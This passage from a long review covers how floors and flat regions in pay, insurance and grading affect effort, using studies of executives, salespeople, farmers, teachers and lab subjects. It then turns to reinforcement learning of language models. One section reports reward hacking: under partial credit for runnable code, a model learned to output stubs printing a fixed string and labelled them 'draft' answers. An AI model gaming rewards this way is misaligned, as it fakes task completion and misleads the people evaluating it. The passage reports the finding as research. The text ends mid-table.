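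In 71% of the study's 893 company-years with detailed payout information, the bonus jumped from zero to a substantial sum at the minimum, so the minimum was a notch as well as the end of a flat region. Across all plans, an executive who just reached the minimum received 28.7% of the target bonus on average. Companies within reach of a bonus lowered their final tax rates mainly when the plan had a jump at the minimum.

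The effect appeared strongest among companies that would have missed the minimum without a late tax change. Part of this relationship comes from the method. Ma and Olson included a company in this group only if it ended above the minimum, so a company with a larger shortfall must have cut its tax bill by more to qualify. They also used reported profit to define the group below the minimum, so they did not entirely avoid the sorting problem that Healy described.

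### What accounts reveal about effort

None of these four studies observed how hard executives worked. An executive can spend a year trying to save a failing business and then raise its estimated tax bill in the last few weeks. Lower reported profit is therefore evidence that executives understand the flat region, but not that they stop working in it.

*Recognition Rules and Accounting-Based Compensation* (Bonham, 2019) cites the economist Kevin Murphy's argument that managers far below the minimum stop producing, particularly if they cannot transfer results to later years. A manager who can carry an extra dollar of profit into next year still has a reason to earn it. Freedom to manipulate the accounts could therefore make managers less likely to give up, though it also makes the accounts less reliable.

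In Bonham's own model, a manager can also have a reason to keep working despite a floor, because accounts often leave out gains and losses that are still uncertain. Suppose a $20 million loss appears in the accounts 90% of the time and a $10 million loss 50% of the time, and the manager loses the bonus only if a loss appears. Halving the loss then raises the chance of a bonus from 10% to 50%, even though the plan pays nothing after either recorded loss. If the accounts instead tend to include large gains and losses that never materialise, a floor protects the manager from those errors but also removes the incentive to improve a very bad result.

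### Sales quotas

Sales records are closer to a measure of effort, especially when they cover individual sellers. *Effort or timing* (Steenburgh, 2008) gives a simple model of a seller who can make at most one sale a month and needs two in three months to earn a bonus. Effort e equals the chance of a sale and lowers the seller's utility by e²/2. If the bonus is worth 0.6, the seller's best effort in the first month is 0.25. In the second month, it rises to 0.42 after a sale and falls to 0.18 after a failure. In the last month, a seller with one sale chooses 0.6, while a seller with none or two makes no effort.

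Sellers can also change the timing of an order without changing how hard they work. A seller just short of the quota may persuade a customer to buy early, while one with no chance of meeting it may delay an order until the next period.

Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts*, looked for both kinds of behaviour in the records of American manufacturers from 1985 to 1992. After accounting for seasonal changes, sales were higher at the end of the companies' fiscal years and lower at the beginning than in the middle. Computer makers had an estimated rise of 5.3% followed by a fall of 6.4%, and makers of office machines had a rise of 4.3% followed by a fall of 4.4%. Changes of similar size in opposite directions suggest that many sellers were moving orders between fiscal years, though Oyer did not observe their contracts.

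Moving orders can be expensive for the employer. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading business software company that paid salespeople higher commission rates as their total sales rose. Salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would benefit them financially. This mispricing cost the company 6 to 8% of its revenue. These salespeople were close enough to a higher rate to gain from a deal, so the study provides evidence about the steep part of the schedule but not about what sellers do when they are far behind.

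Steenburgh followed 2,570 salespeople at a large maker of office equipment from 1999 to 2001, with 50,106 monthly observations covering individuals at every distance from their quota. About half of their pay was salary. The rest came from commission on every sale, bonuses for meeting quarterly and annual quotas, and an extra commission above the annual quota. Independent dealers who sold the company's products had no comparable quarterly or annual quotas, so Steenburgh used their sales to account for customers' buying habits.

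The next table shows how December revenue differed from a seller's usual level, which averaged about $71,000 a month. Standard deviations show the uncertainty in the estimates.

| Share of annual quota reached before December | Change in December revenue | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All | +$92,400 | $10,100 |
| Eleven twelfths to all | +$59,400 | $12,400 |
| Two thirds to eleven twelfths | +$80,500 | $10,900 |
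| One third to two thirds | +$49,000 | $9,300 |
| Up to one third | +$22,600 | $15,300 |
| None | −$25,800 | $13,100 |

Sellers far behind made less of a final push, but only those who had sold nothing all year fell below their usual level. Steenburgh suggests that these sellers gave up, though he does not consider the average decline statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for account managers, who sold the most basic products and made up more than half of the sample. Their revenue fell by $30,500, with a standard deviation of $8,000.

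However, a seller with no sales in eleven months is an unusual case. Illness, a new job or a poor territory could explain both the earlier failure and a bad December. Sellers who had reached up to a third of their quota are a better test, because many of them had almost no chance of the bonus but were still making sales. Their December revenue did not fall below normal. This may be because the company still paid them commission on each sale, so selling more raised their pay even if they missed the bonus.

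Steenburgh also found little sign that sellers moved orders from one period to another. Sales did not fall significantly after quarterly or annual deadlines, and orders brought forward could explain only about 10% of the December increase. When he used averages for entire sales forces and ignored the quarterly bonuses, he found a December rise of 20% and a January fall of 29%, which looked like a shift in timing. When he included the quarterly bonuses, the rise was 77% and the fall was 31%. Quarterly deadlines had also raised sales in other months, which made the December rise look smaller when he ignored them. Oyer's estimates could have a similar problem, because he could not see whether companies paid bonuses during the year.

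### Replacing the quota with commission

Misra and Nair (2011), in *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, studied three years of records for 87 salespeople at an American contact lens maker. The company paid a salary plus commission on quarterly sales between a quota and a ceiling, so sales below the quota or above the ceiling earned no commission. Sales were low early in the quarter and rose towards its end, which suggests that sellers postponed effort until they could see whether it would pay.

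Misra and Nair estimated how each seller would respond to other plans and advised the company to remove the quota and the ceiling. After the company adopted a new plan, revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year. This fits the prediction that sellers work more steadily when each sale pays the same. But the change also removed the ceiling, so the 9% does not measure how much effort the company had been losing from sellers who were far behind.

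A pharmaceutical company made a similar change, from quota bonuses to an equivalent commission plan. *Bonuses versus Commissions* (2013) uses 14,000 monthly observations from 458 of its sales territories over three years. The commission plan produced more revenue in the short term and less movement of orders between periods. But sellers under commission neglected tasks that did not directly affect their measured sales. Once sellers have met a quota, they lose little by spending time on such tasks, so a flat region can have some value to the employer.

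Sellers may also care about reaching a kink for its own sake. In *Kinks as Goals*, Kuhn and Yu studied small retail teams whose commission rate rose at several sales levels. Standard theory predicts that few teams should finish near such a kink, just as few agents under the max(10, y) schedule should finish just above 10. Instead, teams clustered at the kinks, and they sold more per day on average when a kink or bonus was within reach. Kuhn and Yu argue that the kinks served as goals. If so, removing a kink could weaken motivation even where the change in pay alone would strengthen it.

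### Sales staff with a guaranteed minimum wage

The American retailer that Coviello and colleagues studied had a floor on pay. Its sales staff earned about $6 an hour in base pay and another $6 in commission, and the company topped up anyone whose average hourly pay for the week fell below the local minimum wage. In a typical month, 42% of the sales staff received at least one top-up. The main analysis compares more than 10,000 salespeople in over 200 stores near borders where the minimum wage rose on one side only.

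A $1 increase in the minimum raised sales per hour by 4.5% on average. The increase was largest, at 22.6%, among people who had earned only the minimum in the previous month, and who needed a top-up in about half of all weeks. Sales per hour rose by 8.2% among middle earners and by 2.3% among the highest earners, though the 2.3% rise is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Coviello and colleagues attribute these gains to workers' fear of losing a job that now pays better. The lowest earners also had the largest fall in dismissals and other departures, as this explanation predicts. Coviello, Deserranno and Persico (2024) later found in *Gender Disparities in the Welfare Effect of the Minimum Wage* that women raised their effort more than men in the same job. They attribute the difference to women's worse alternatives elsewhere, which gave women a stronger reason to keep the job.

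The results for supervision support the same explanation. After a $1 increase, sales per hour rose by 6.6% in stores with more supervisors per worker, but fell by 9.4% in the quarter of stores with the fewest. In those stores, the lowest earners' sales hardly changed, and the estimated fall was among people who earned more. The model predicts this pattern because unsupervised workers who can never earn more than the floor already make no effort, so only those who sometimes earn more can reduce theirs. However, the fall among the highest earners was not statistically significant on its own, and the company did not assign supervisors to stores at random.

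These monthly averages cannot show whether a seller gave up partway through a bad week. The company calculated top-ups weekly, so a seller who had earned little by Friday might have had no financial reason to try for one more sale. Good weeks later in the month could hide this. Daily sales and each seller's pay so far that week would be a better test.

### Schools judged by pass rates

A school judged by its pass rate may get no credit for raising a pupil's score, even when the pupil's own grade rises with every extra point. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and extra teaching would raise any pupil's score by 5. Helping a pupil who would otherwise score 57 raises the school's pass rate, while helping one who would score 30 does not. If the school were judged by its average score, both improvements would count equally.

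In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied two reforms that put pressure on Chicago schools to meet such standards: a district programme that began in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002. They compared pupils tested after each reform with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. Reading and mathematics scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range, but not for the lowest-scoring pupils. The evidence for gains among the strongest pupils was mixed.

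Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of pass mark affects how much time teachers devote to pupils of different abilities. Teachers might shift their effort to pupils closer to the pass mark without working any less overall. For a pupil far below it, the effect would be much the same as if the teacher had given up.

But the study measured scores and did not directly observe how teachers spent their time. Some schools may not have known how to help the weakest pupils, or may have chosen lessons that were too hard for them. Rewarding schools for each pupil's improvement would help separate these explanations.

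### Fund managers who fall behind

Mutual fund companies earn fees in proportion to the money they manage, so they gain when a good year attracts new investors. Suppose a fund that beats the market by 10 points attracts $50 million, one that matches it attracts nothing, and one that trails by 10 points loses $10 million. A manager who is level with the market can take an even bet on gaining or losing 10 points and raise the expected inflow by $20 million. The bet doesn't change the fund's expected return, but its investors bear the extra risk.

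Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested for such behaviour in 334 growth-oriented American funds from 1976 to 1991. They divided the funds into winners and losers by their returns partway through each year, and compared how much returns varied before and after that point. The losers increased their variability more than the winners did. The difference grew over the period, as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance.

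A fund's returns can become more variable even if its manager changes nothing, and the way researchers measure risk can also affect the result. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found the same pattern as Brown and colleagues in monthly returns but not in daily returns. He attributed the monthly result to a statistical bias that arises when one day's return helps predict the next.

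Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, had more direct evidence because they could see which shares the funds held. They estimated how investors had responded to the past performance of growth funds and growth-and-income funds between 1982 and 1992, and used this to work out which funds would gain from taking more or less risk late in the year. When they compared the funds' holdings in September and December, they found that managers had changed the riskiness of their portfolios in line with these incentives. These changes are hard to explain as giving up, since a manager has to make new trades to change a portfolio's risk in this way.

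## Controlled experiments with people

In ordinary records, people with some form of protection often differed from everyone else before they got it. For example, He, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Moral hazard and adverse selection effects of cost-of-production crop insurance*, found signs that Philippine farmers who spend little on fertiliser and pesticide tend to choose policies that cover only weather damage. An experimenter avoids this problem by assigning protection at random. The groups are then alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from the protection or from chance, and a large sample limits the effect of chance.

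### Insured and uninsured plots on the same farm

Between 2010 and 2012, Gunnsteinsson enrolled 569 rice farmers in the Bicol region of the Philippines, nearly all with two or more plots. Each season the farmers ranked the plots they most wanted to insure. A lottery then gave two thirds of the farmers free insurance on a random half of their plots, and 30% none. The remaining few received insurance on their first choice and on a random half of their other plots, so every farmer had a reason to rank honestly.

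The main analysis compares insured and uninsured plots of the same farmer in the same season, so differences between farmers in skill, wealth or attitude to risk cannot explain the result. Pests and crop diseases destroyed about 7.7% of the harvest on uninsured plots. The loss was 1.66 percentage points higher on insured plots, an increase of 21.5%. Innovations for Poverty Action, which ran the fieldwork, put the increase at about 25% in an earlier summary, *Hidden Information and Market Failures for Crop Insurance in the Philippines*. Neither account finds a difference in damage from typhoons and floods.

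Farmers can limit pest damage by removing infected plants, setting out rat poison and checking the field often. They can do little about a typhoon, and ditches and flood barriers are rarely practical because the plots lie side by side on a large plain. If insurance reduces care, it should therefore increase pest damage but not storm damage, which is what happened.

The comparison also helps to rule out exaggeration. Farmers reported their own damage, and those hoping for a payout might overstate losses on an insured plot, but they would have had the same reason to overstate storm losses. The check is imperfect because neighbours and officials can see typhoon damage, while an exaggerated rat problem is harder to disprove.

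Without a lottery, a study could have badly overstated the effect of insurance. Farmers' first-choice plots for insurance lost 2.1 points more of their harvest to pests and disease than their other plots, and 2.45 points more to typhoons and floods. If every farmer had insured the first choice, insured plots would have shown about 3.8 points more pest damage, more than twice the true effect of insurance. They would also have shown more storm damage, although insurance had no detectable effect on it.

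The published version of the study, *Experimental identification of asymmetric information* (Gunnsteinsson, 2020), reports that preventable damage doubled on insured plots among farmers who had high trust in the insurer. This makes sense because a farmer who doubts that the insurer will pay has less reason to reduce effort. Trust was not assigned at random, so trusting farmers may have differed in other ways. The farmers also preferred to insure plots far from home, which suggests that some of them expected to visit those plots less often once they were insured.

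### How much the farmers still had to lose

The Philippine policy left farmers with much more to lose than the American crop guarantee does. The Philippine policy paid up to 20,000 pesos (about $430) per hectare, in proportion to the share of the harvest lost, but only if a single event destroyed at least 10%. If the outbreak was local to the farm, the payout could not exceed 30% of the maximum.

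Suppose an undamaged hectare would produce rice worth 63,000 pesos, close to the trial average. If we ignore an adjustment for when the loss occurs, a local outbreak would leave the farmer with these amounts in pesos.

| Share of harvest lost | Value of remaining rice | Payout | Farmer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59,850 | 0 | 59,850 |
| 9% | 57,330 | 0 | 57,330 |
| 10% | 56,700 | 2,000 | 58,700 |
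| 30% | 44,100 | 6,000 | 50,100 |
| 40% | 37,800 | 6,000 | 43,800 |

A farmer who has lost 9% of the harvest does better if the loss reaches 10%. Between 10% and 30%, saving another 1% of the harvest preserves 630 pesos of rice but reduces the payout by 200, so the farmer keeps about two thirds of the benefit. Above 30%, a farmer in a local outbreak keeps all of the benefit again, so the reward for saving the crop is highest when the damage is worst. In a widespread outbreak, the payout keeps rising with the loss, so the farmer still keeps about two thirds. The policy therefore has no flat region in either case.

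Farmers can still give up in the strict sense under this policy. If saving 1% of the harvest costs 500 pesos of work, it is worth doing for 630 pesos of rice but not for 430. The trial shows that even a partial reduction in the reward for care can noticeably increase damage, but its estimates do not measure how people respond when the reward disappears completely.

### What the farmers did differently

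Farmers spent 5% less on fertiliser for their insured plots, or 3 to 4% less when Gunnsteinsson limited the influence of extreme values. Fertiliser does not protect a crop from rats, so spending less on it is not in itself doing less to protect the crop. But the insurer paid by the share of the harvest lost, so a well-fertilised hectare that failed brought no larger a payout than a neglected one. Farmers also gain less from fertilising a crop if they expect to lose more of it to pests. The value of the harvest did not change measurably.

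Farmers said they had chosen seed partly for its resistance to pests or disease on 15% of uninsured plots and 13% of insured ones. Spending on pesticides and rat poison did not differ between insured and uninsured plots. Gunnsteinsson suspects that most of the effect came from day-to-day care, such as watching for outbreaks and pulling out infested plants, which the surveys could not measure well.

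Some farmers may also have shifted care from their insured plots to their uninsured ones. This would explain why uninsured plots had less pest damage when their owner had insurance on another plot than when the owner had none. If so, the difference between plots overstates how much total care fell. But the uninsured plots of partly insured farmers also had more storm damage, which a change in care can't explain. Gunnsteinsson thinks that farmers in the uninsured group who had suffered heavy storm losses refused the final survey out of disappointment. In that group, 21% of farmers dropped out, compared with 14% of insured farmers.

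The trial did not record when farmers gave up on a failing crop. Surveyors visited after planting and again after the harvest, and asked for the season's total losses from each cause. Extra pest damage could mean that a farmer inspected the plot less often from the start, or found an infestation in the eighth week and gave up on the crop. Farmers choose seed before any damage occurs, so at least a little of the response was reduced prevention. Gunnsteinsson expected farmers to keep treating visible outbreaks because the insurance covered only part of the loss, and the unchanged spending on chemicals is consistent with that. The Kansas records show moral hazard mainly in poor years, which suggests more neglect of crops already in trouble, but they lack random assignment.

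### A lemonade stand with unpaid early periods

Protection made people less careful in the Philippines, but Ederer and Manso found that protection from early failure can also improve performance. Their laboratory experiment, in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), tests Manso's theory that a principal who wants new ideas should tolerate early failure and reward later success.

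Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose a location, a price, a colour, and the amounts of sugar and lemon, then saw their profit and one customer comment. In a letter, the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried to sell anywhere else. The best location was by the school, but customers there wanted a different drink at a lower price. Someone who moved the stand without changing the recipe would lose money at first.

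The researchers randomly assigned 293 people to five pay schemes, in an experimental currency worth 100 francs to the dollar:

- a fixed wage of 50 francs per period
- half of all profits
- half of the profits from the last ten periods only (the exploration contract)
- the exploration contract with a threat of termination, which ended the experiment after ten periods for anyone whose profits so far were below 800 francs
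- the same contract and threat, plus 250 francs for anyone terminated.

| Pay scheme | First ten periods spent outside the business district | Sold at the school in the final period | Highest profit in one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% | 128 |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% | 117 |
| Exploration contract | 82% | 80% | 145 |
| With termination | 47% | 45% | 126 |
| With termination and payment | 59% | 65% | 134 |

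The last two columns leave out people whose stand closed after ten periods. Average profit over all 20 periods was 111 francs under the exploration contract, 102 under the fixed wage and 96 under the half share.

People on the exploration contract worked through the first ten periods even though their pay was flat until the eleventh, which a simple account of effort would not predict. Over the whole experiment they spent 31 seconds on each decision, about as long as people who earned half of all profits, compared with 24 seconds for people on the fixed wage. Even during the unpaid periods they took significantly longer than people on the fixed wage, and they were also more likely to keep careful notes of what they had tried. What they learned early on could earn them money later, whereas people on the fixed wage could never profit from a discovery.

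People who earned half of all profits also worked hard, but mostly at adjusting the old recipe, because each failed experiment cut their pay at once. This mattered most for the more risk-averse, who explored less and were less likely to end up at the school. Under the exploration contract, risk aversion made only a small difference, which could have been chance.

A participant might also read the exploration contract as a hint that exploring is a good idea. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 other people both contracts and had each person roll a die to determine which one they got. The school was the final location for 69% of those who got the exploration contract and 39% of those who got the half share, so the incentive mattered even when the contract could not serve as a hint.

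### The threat of termination

The threat of termination removed most of the benefit of the exploration contract. People could reach 800 francs by staying in the business district, so many stayed there. Paying 250 francs to those who failed restored some of the exploration, raising the share of early periods spent outside the district from 47% to 59%.

The payment's effect on final success is less certain. Among people whose stand stayed open, 65% ended up at the school with the payment and 45% without it. But 27% of stands closed with the payment and 18% without it, so the people remaining in the two groups may have differed. When the researchers compared everyone's location choices after ten periods, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

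The payment rewarded failure but was too small to make it attractive. Someone who just reached the threshold and kept earning 80 francs a period would receive 400 francs from the last ten periods. A payment of 600 francs would have exceeded that, and some people might then have failed on purpose and gone home early. The experiment therefore supports a modest payment after failure, combined with a larger reward for carrying on successfully.

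This evidence comes from one laboratory task that lasted about an hour. Huang (2025) registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

### When early effort is worth nothing later

A second experiment by Ederer and Manso shows when the exploration contract fails. Thirty people played a gold-prospecting game under several pay schemes. In each of two periods, a player could stay at home for free, search a familiar mountain or search a new one. The familiar mountain cost 0.25 nuggets to search and yielded 100 nuggets half the time. The new mountain cost 0.75 nuggets and was either rich, yielding 100 nuggets every time, or empty. Under the exploration contract, players received 10% of the gold they found in the second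 period and nothing for the first.

If the new mountain has a 35% chance of being rich, a player who searches it first will return to it if it is rich and otherwise switch to the familiar one. The expected earnings after costs are

0.35 × (10 − 0.75) + 0.65 × (5 − 0.25) − 0.75 = 5.58 nuggets.

A player who stays at home first and then searches the familiar mountain expects 5 − 0.25 = 4.75. The early search is unpaid, but the information it provides is worth more than the search costs. If the chance of a rich mountain is only 5%, the same calculation gives 4.23, and staying at home is better.

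| Chance that the new mountain is rich | Stayed at home first | Searched the familiar mountain first | Searched the new mountain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 | 5 | 24 |
| 5% | 17 | 11 | 2 |

Only the value of the information differed between the two rows; the players and the contract were the same. When players instead received 10% of the gold from both periods, nobody stayed at home at the 5% chance, but only 9 of 30 searched the new mountain at the 35% chance. An employer who kept the rest of the gold would have earned more from the exploration contract in the 35% case (91 nuggets against 87) and much less in the 5% case (59 against 76).

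This explains much of the contrast with the Philippines. A rice farmer who neglects an insured plot learns nothing that improves the next harvest, and careful weeding this season brings little benefit the next. Insurance therefore lowers the reward for care without adding a reason to experiment. Another difference is that the exploration contract paid the lemonade sellers nothing for a bad early result, whereas the Philippine insurer paid more as the damage increased.

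### Teachers with a guaranteed minimum

An Indian experiment used a pay rule very similar to the max(10, y) schedule. Teachers in rural schools normally earned 1,000 rupees (about $22) for a month of 21 teaching days. According to J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, teachers in the experimental schools earned 50 rupees for each valid day, with a guaranteed minimum of 500 rupees. They proved each day's attendance with two photographs of themselves and their pupils, taken at least five hours apart.

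Monthly pay ranged from 500 to 1,300 rupees. The daily rate must have counted towards the minimum, because adding it on top would have given 1,550 rupees for an ordinary month of 21 days. Pay was either 500 rupees or 50 rupees per day taught, whichever was larger. A teacher with four valid days and only five school days left in the month would get 500 rupees whether or not they came to work again.

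*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) found that teacher absence fell by 21 percentage points compared with ordinary schools, and that pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. The cameras and the new pay rule were introduced together, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of money from the effect of monitoring. The researchers therefore also estimated a model of how teachers decide when to work, and concluded that teachers responded strongly to the money.

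The teachers' previous salary was meant to cover the whole month, so the new rule mainly added a reward for attendance above ten days. These gains therefore don't show that a guaranteed minimum is harmless. To measure the effect of the minimum itself, researchers would have to pay two groups the same 50 rupees a day, guarantee 500 rupees to only one of them, and compare attendance after a bad start to the month.

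In contests, too, people who are far behind gain little from a small improvement. In a laboratory contest with several rounds of memory tasks, low performers tried harder when the experimenter moved the winning cutoff closer to them and less hard when the experimenter moved it further away. High performers did not respond the same way. Since the task stayed the same, it is hard to explain the low performers' change in effort by their not knowing how to do better.

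## Training runs in which failure earns nothing or a little

In group-relative training, rewards produce no update when all of a language model's answers to a prompt receive the same reward. Researchers have measured how often this happens when failure earns nothing. Some have also given failed answers a small reward, and the results depended heavily on what the model had to do to get it.

### How often every answer fails

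Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and only correct answers earned a reward. All 16 answers were wrong for nearly 45% of problems early in training and for about 35% at the end.

*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar share, more than 35%, while training models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. It also compared two versions of group-relative training at many points during training. A higher share of all-wrong problems went with a lower relative test score (correlation −0.86). This doesn't prove that the all-wrong groups slowed learning, because a weaker model also fails on more problems.

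Tied groups, in which every answer earns the same reward, can be more common than a model's average accuracy suggests. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with four answers per problem. If the model had solved every problem 25% of the time, about its accuracy before training, 32% of groups would have been tied. In a run they logged in detail, 69% were. All four answers were wrong in 55% of groups and right in 14.5%. The model solved some problems almost every time and others almost never, so fewer groups had a mixture of right and wrong answers.

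A model can still learn when nearly every group of attempts contains no success. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to solve programming contest problems in Fortran, a language it barely knew. Before training, 0.09% of its programs passed all the tests. At that rate, about 3% of groups of 32 programs would contain a success if all problems were equally hard. The rewards were zero for the first several steps, but after one pass through the problems, the model's score on a separate benchmark had risen from about 0% to 15%. The prompts included some advice on Fortran, which may have helped produce the first successes. Two smaller models did not improve on the same problems in other languages, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

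### Learning from groups with no correct answer

Nie and colleagues scored every correct answer +1 and every wrong answer −1 during training, instead of comparing each answer with the group's average. If all four answers are wrong, the update makes each of them less likely. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so other answers become more likely, including the correct one.

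Suppose a model gives the correct answer 10% of the time, a common wrong answer 60% of the time and a rarer wrong answer 30% of the time. All four attempts in a group are wrong 66% of the time. If each answer has its own adjustable score, as in Shang and colleagues' simple model, a group of four wrong attempts changes the scores by the following average amounts, before multiplying by the training step size.

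| Answer | Probability | Comparison with the group average | Fixed scores of +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 0 | +0.10 |
| Common wrong answer | 60% | 0 | −0.07 |
| Rarer wrong answer | 30% | 0 | −0.03 |

The correct answer's gain equals its current probability, so the gain is a hundred times smaller when the model gives that answer 0.1% of the time than when it gives it 10% of the time. The fixed scores can therefore help a model that sometimes succeeds, but they provide very little information about what a model that never succeeds should do instead. In the experiments, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored 17.4% on the test both before and after training.

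With groups of four, the fixed scores gave Qwen3.5-9B an average test accuracy of 73.8% over seven runs, against 28.4% for the usual comparison with the group average. The untrained model scored 25.5%. A third rule, which gave each wrong answer in an all-wrong group a weight of −0.25, reached 45.9%. With groups of eight, which are less often tied, the usual method reached 81.7% and the fixed scores 85.8%.

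These numbers probably overstate how much mathematics the model learned from the fixed scores. In a second test on 200 of the GSM8K questions, with different settings, the untrained model already solved 81.4%, so much of the gain in the main test may have come from learning to finish in time or to present answers in the form required for grading. In the second test, the model trained with fixed scores reached 93.2% and the one trained with group averages 85.3%. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, fixed scores did worse than the usual method with groups of eight, averaging 29.3% over three runs (ranging from 21% to 43%) against 32.3%.

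Feng and colleagues instead give wrong answers different rewards according to how confident the model was. In their formula, a wrong answer with probability π earns

−π/(D − π),

where D is a measure of the problem's difficulty and equals 1 if only one answer is correct. With D = 1, a wrong answer that the model gives half the time earns −1, while one that it gives a tenth of the time earns −0.11. The rewards in an all-wrong group are no longer equal, so comparing them with the group average produces an update away from the confident mistake and towards less common answers. Feng and colleagues found that this improved results for both models they tested, mostly on harder problems. The method assumes that an unusual answer is worth exploring, although it may be just as wrong as the common one.

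Drawing more answers avoids that assumption. Zhang and colleagues start with eight answers per problem. If all are wrong, the program draws two more at a time until one is correct or the budget runs out. This raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by 26%. For problems that still have none, the program replaces the observed success rate with a cautious estimate. After eight failures, for example, the estimate is 1/10 instead of 0, so each wrong answer counts as slightly below average. These changes, combined with discarding surplus answers before each update, cut total computation by about 48% without lowering test scores.

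### Paying for a program that runs

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tested partial credit. They trained Qwen3-4B on 5,369 contest problems to write programs in Lua, another language that is rare in training data. A program earned 1 if it passed every test. In two of the runs, a program that ran without an error but produced wrong output earned 0.2, while one that crashed still earned 0.

The next table shows the percentage of programs that passed every test after training. The paper's text compares the partial-credit runs with a Fortran model, but its table lists the Lua model, which is the natural comparison.

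| Reward during training | 105 held-out contest problems | Separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 24.76 | 23.00 |
| With partial credit, run 1 | 13.33 | 18.57 |
| With partial credit, run 2 | 15.62 | 20.16 |

During training, the reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward for correct programs. Many of the programs the researchers inspected ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". The model often called such a program a "draft" answer.

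The partial-credit models still improved on the untrained model, which scored 11% on the benchmark. The benchmark scores are weaker evidence that partial credit does harm than the held-out scores are. Two other all-or-nothing runs with the same group size scored 19.9% and 21.6% on the benchmark, so the better partial-credit run was within the ordinary range for all-or-nothing runs. The gap on the held-out problems is much larger, but the paper gives only one all-or-nothing result for them.

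A little algebra shows why printing "0" was attractive. Suppose an honest attempt passes every test with probability p and crashes with probability c. Its expected reward is

p + 0.2(1 − p − c).

The program that prints "0" almost never crashes or passes, so it almost always earns 0.2. Compared with that, an honest attempt gains 0.8 if it passes and loses 0.2 if it crashes, so it is better on average only if its chance of passing is more than a quarter of its chance of crashing. If 40% of honest attempts crash, more than 10% must pass. With the all-or-nothing reward, an honest attempt is better whenever it has any chance of passing.

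The same credit would have been more damaging in OCaml, another of the study's languages. About 55% of the untrained model's OCaml programs had syntax errors, and it solved about 1% of the benchmark problems. If every syntax error stopped a program from running, honest attempts would have needed a success rate of almost 14% to earn more than the stub on average.

Reducing the credit from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers this threshold to a success rate of c/19 for honest attempts. But the training method divides each group's rewards by their spread, which largely cancels the change on hard problems. Suppose that in a group of eight programs, five crash, two honest ones run but give wrong output, and one prints "0". The three that run each receive an advantage of 1.29, whether the credit is 0.2 or 0.02. The smaller credit makes a difference only in groups where at least one program passes.

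Once the model writes only programs that run, groups without a correct program are tied again, now at 0.2 each.

The training did not penalize effort, so the stubs' advantage was avoiding crashes rather than saving work. In this respect, the 0.2 reward worked like an opt-out payment. The all-or-nothing run started from the same model and solved many more of the held-out problems, so the partial-credit runs fell short of what the model could have learned.

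### When a better failure is reinforced

Graded rewards can lead group-relative training to reinforce failures. In *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model Qwen3-8B learned to judge which of two solutions to a problem was correct, rating each −2, −1, 1 or 2. It earned 1 for rating the correct solution much higher, 0.5 for rating it slightly higher, −1 for rating the two equally or slightly preferring the wrong one, and −2 for strongly preferring the wrong one.

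In one of the paper's examples, the model rated the correct solution −1 and the wrong solution 1, and so earned a reward of −1. The average reward in that answer's group was −1.125, as it would be if seven answers earned −1 and one earned −2. Because the answer scored 0.125 above average, the update made the wrong judgement more likely. In a batch from early in training, 18% of all answers were failures reinforced in this way.

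Garg and colleagues prevented this by keeping the comparison level at or above 0, the boundary between right and wrong judgements. The answer in the example then scores −1 instead of +0.125. The change also provides a training signal in groups where every answer earns −1, because those answers now all fall below the comparison level.

The new rule had modest effects. A model trained with it to judge programs averaged 61.7% on mathematics, against 60.2% with ordinary training, but 65.5% on programs, against 67.1%. When the model was trained on mathematics instead, the new rule raised its score on programs by only 0.2 percentage points and lowered its score on mathematics by 1.5 points. Garg and colleagues take this as a sign that the new rule teaches skills that transfer better, but the evidence is much stronger for transfer from programs to mathematics than for the reverse.

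Useful partial credit also works by reinforcing a failure because it beats other failures. A proof with nine correct steps should become more likely than one with two, even if both are wrong. The rule in CoRPO removes this reinforcement, although it still discourages worse failures more than better ones. That makes sense when the better failure is just a milder mistake, but it could slow learning when the better failure is partway to a solution.

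### Credit for real progress

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) tried to reward only steps towards a solution. They start with a worked solution that the model being trained does not see, and list its intermediate results, such as the lemmas in a long proof. Another model checks which of these results each answer reaches, and the answer earns credit for each new one. An answer that reaches the final result gets credit for the whole list, even if it took a different route.

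Partial credit matters most for long tasks. If a task has ten independent parts and the model solves each half the time, only one answer in 1,024 solves all ten, so most groups of answers would earn nothing under an all-or-nothing reward. But the number of solved parts varies from answer to answer, so partial credit almost always gives the model something to learn from.

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on artificial mathematics problems that needed 8, 16 or 24 reasoning steps. The table shows the percentage solved after the same amount of training.

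| Reward during training | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
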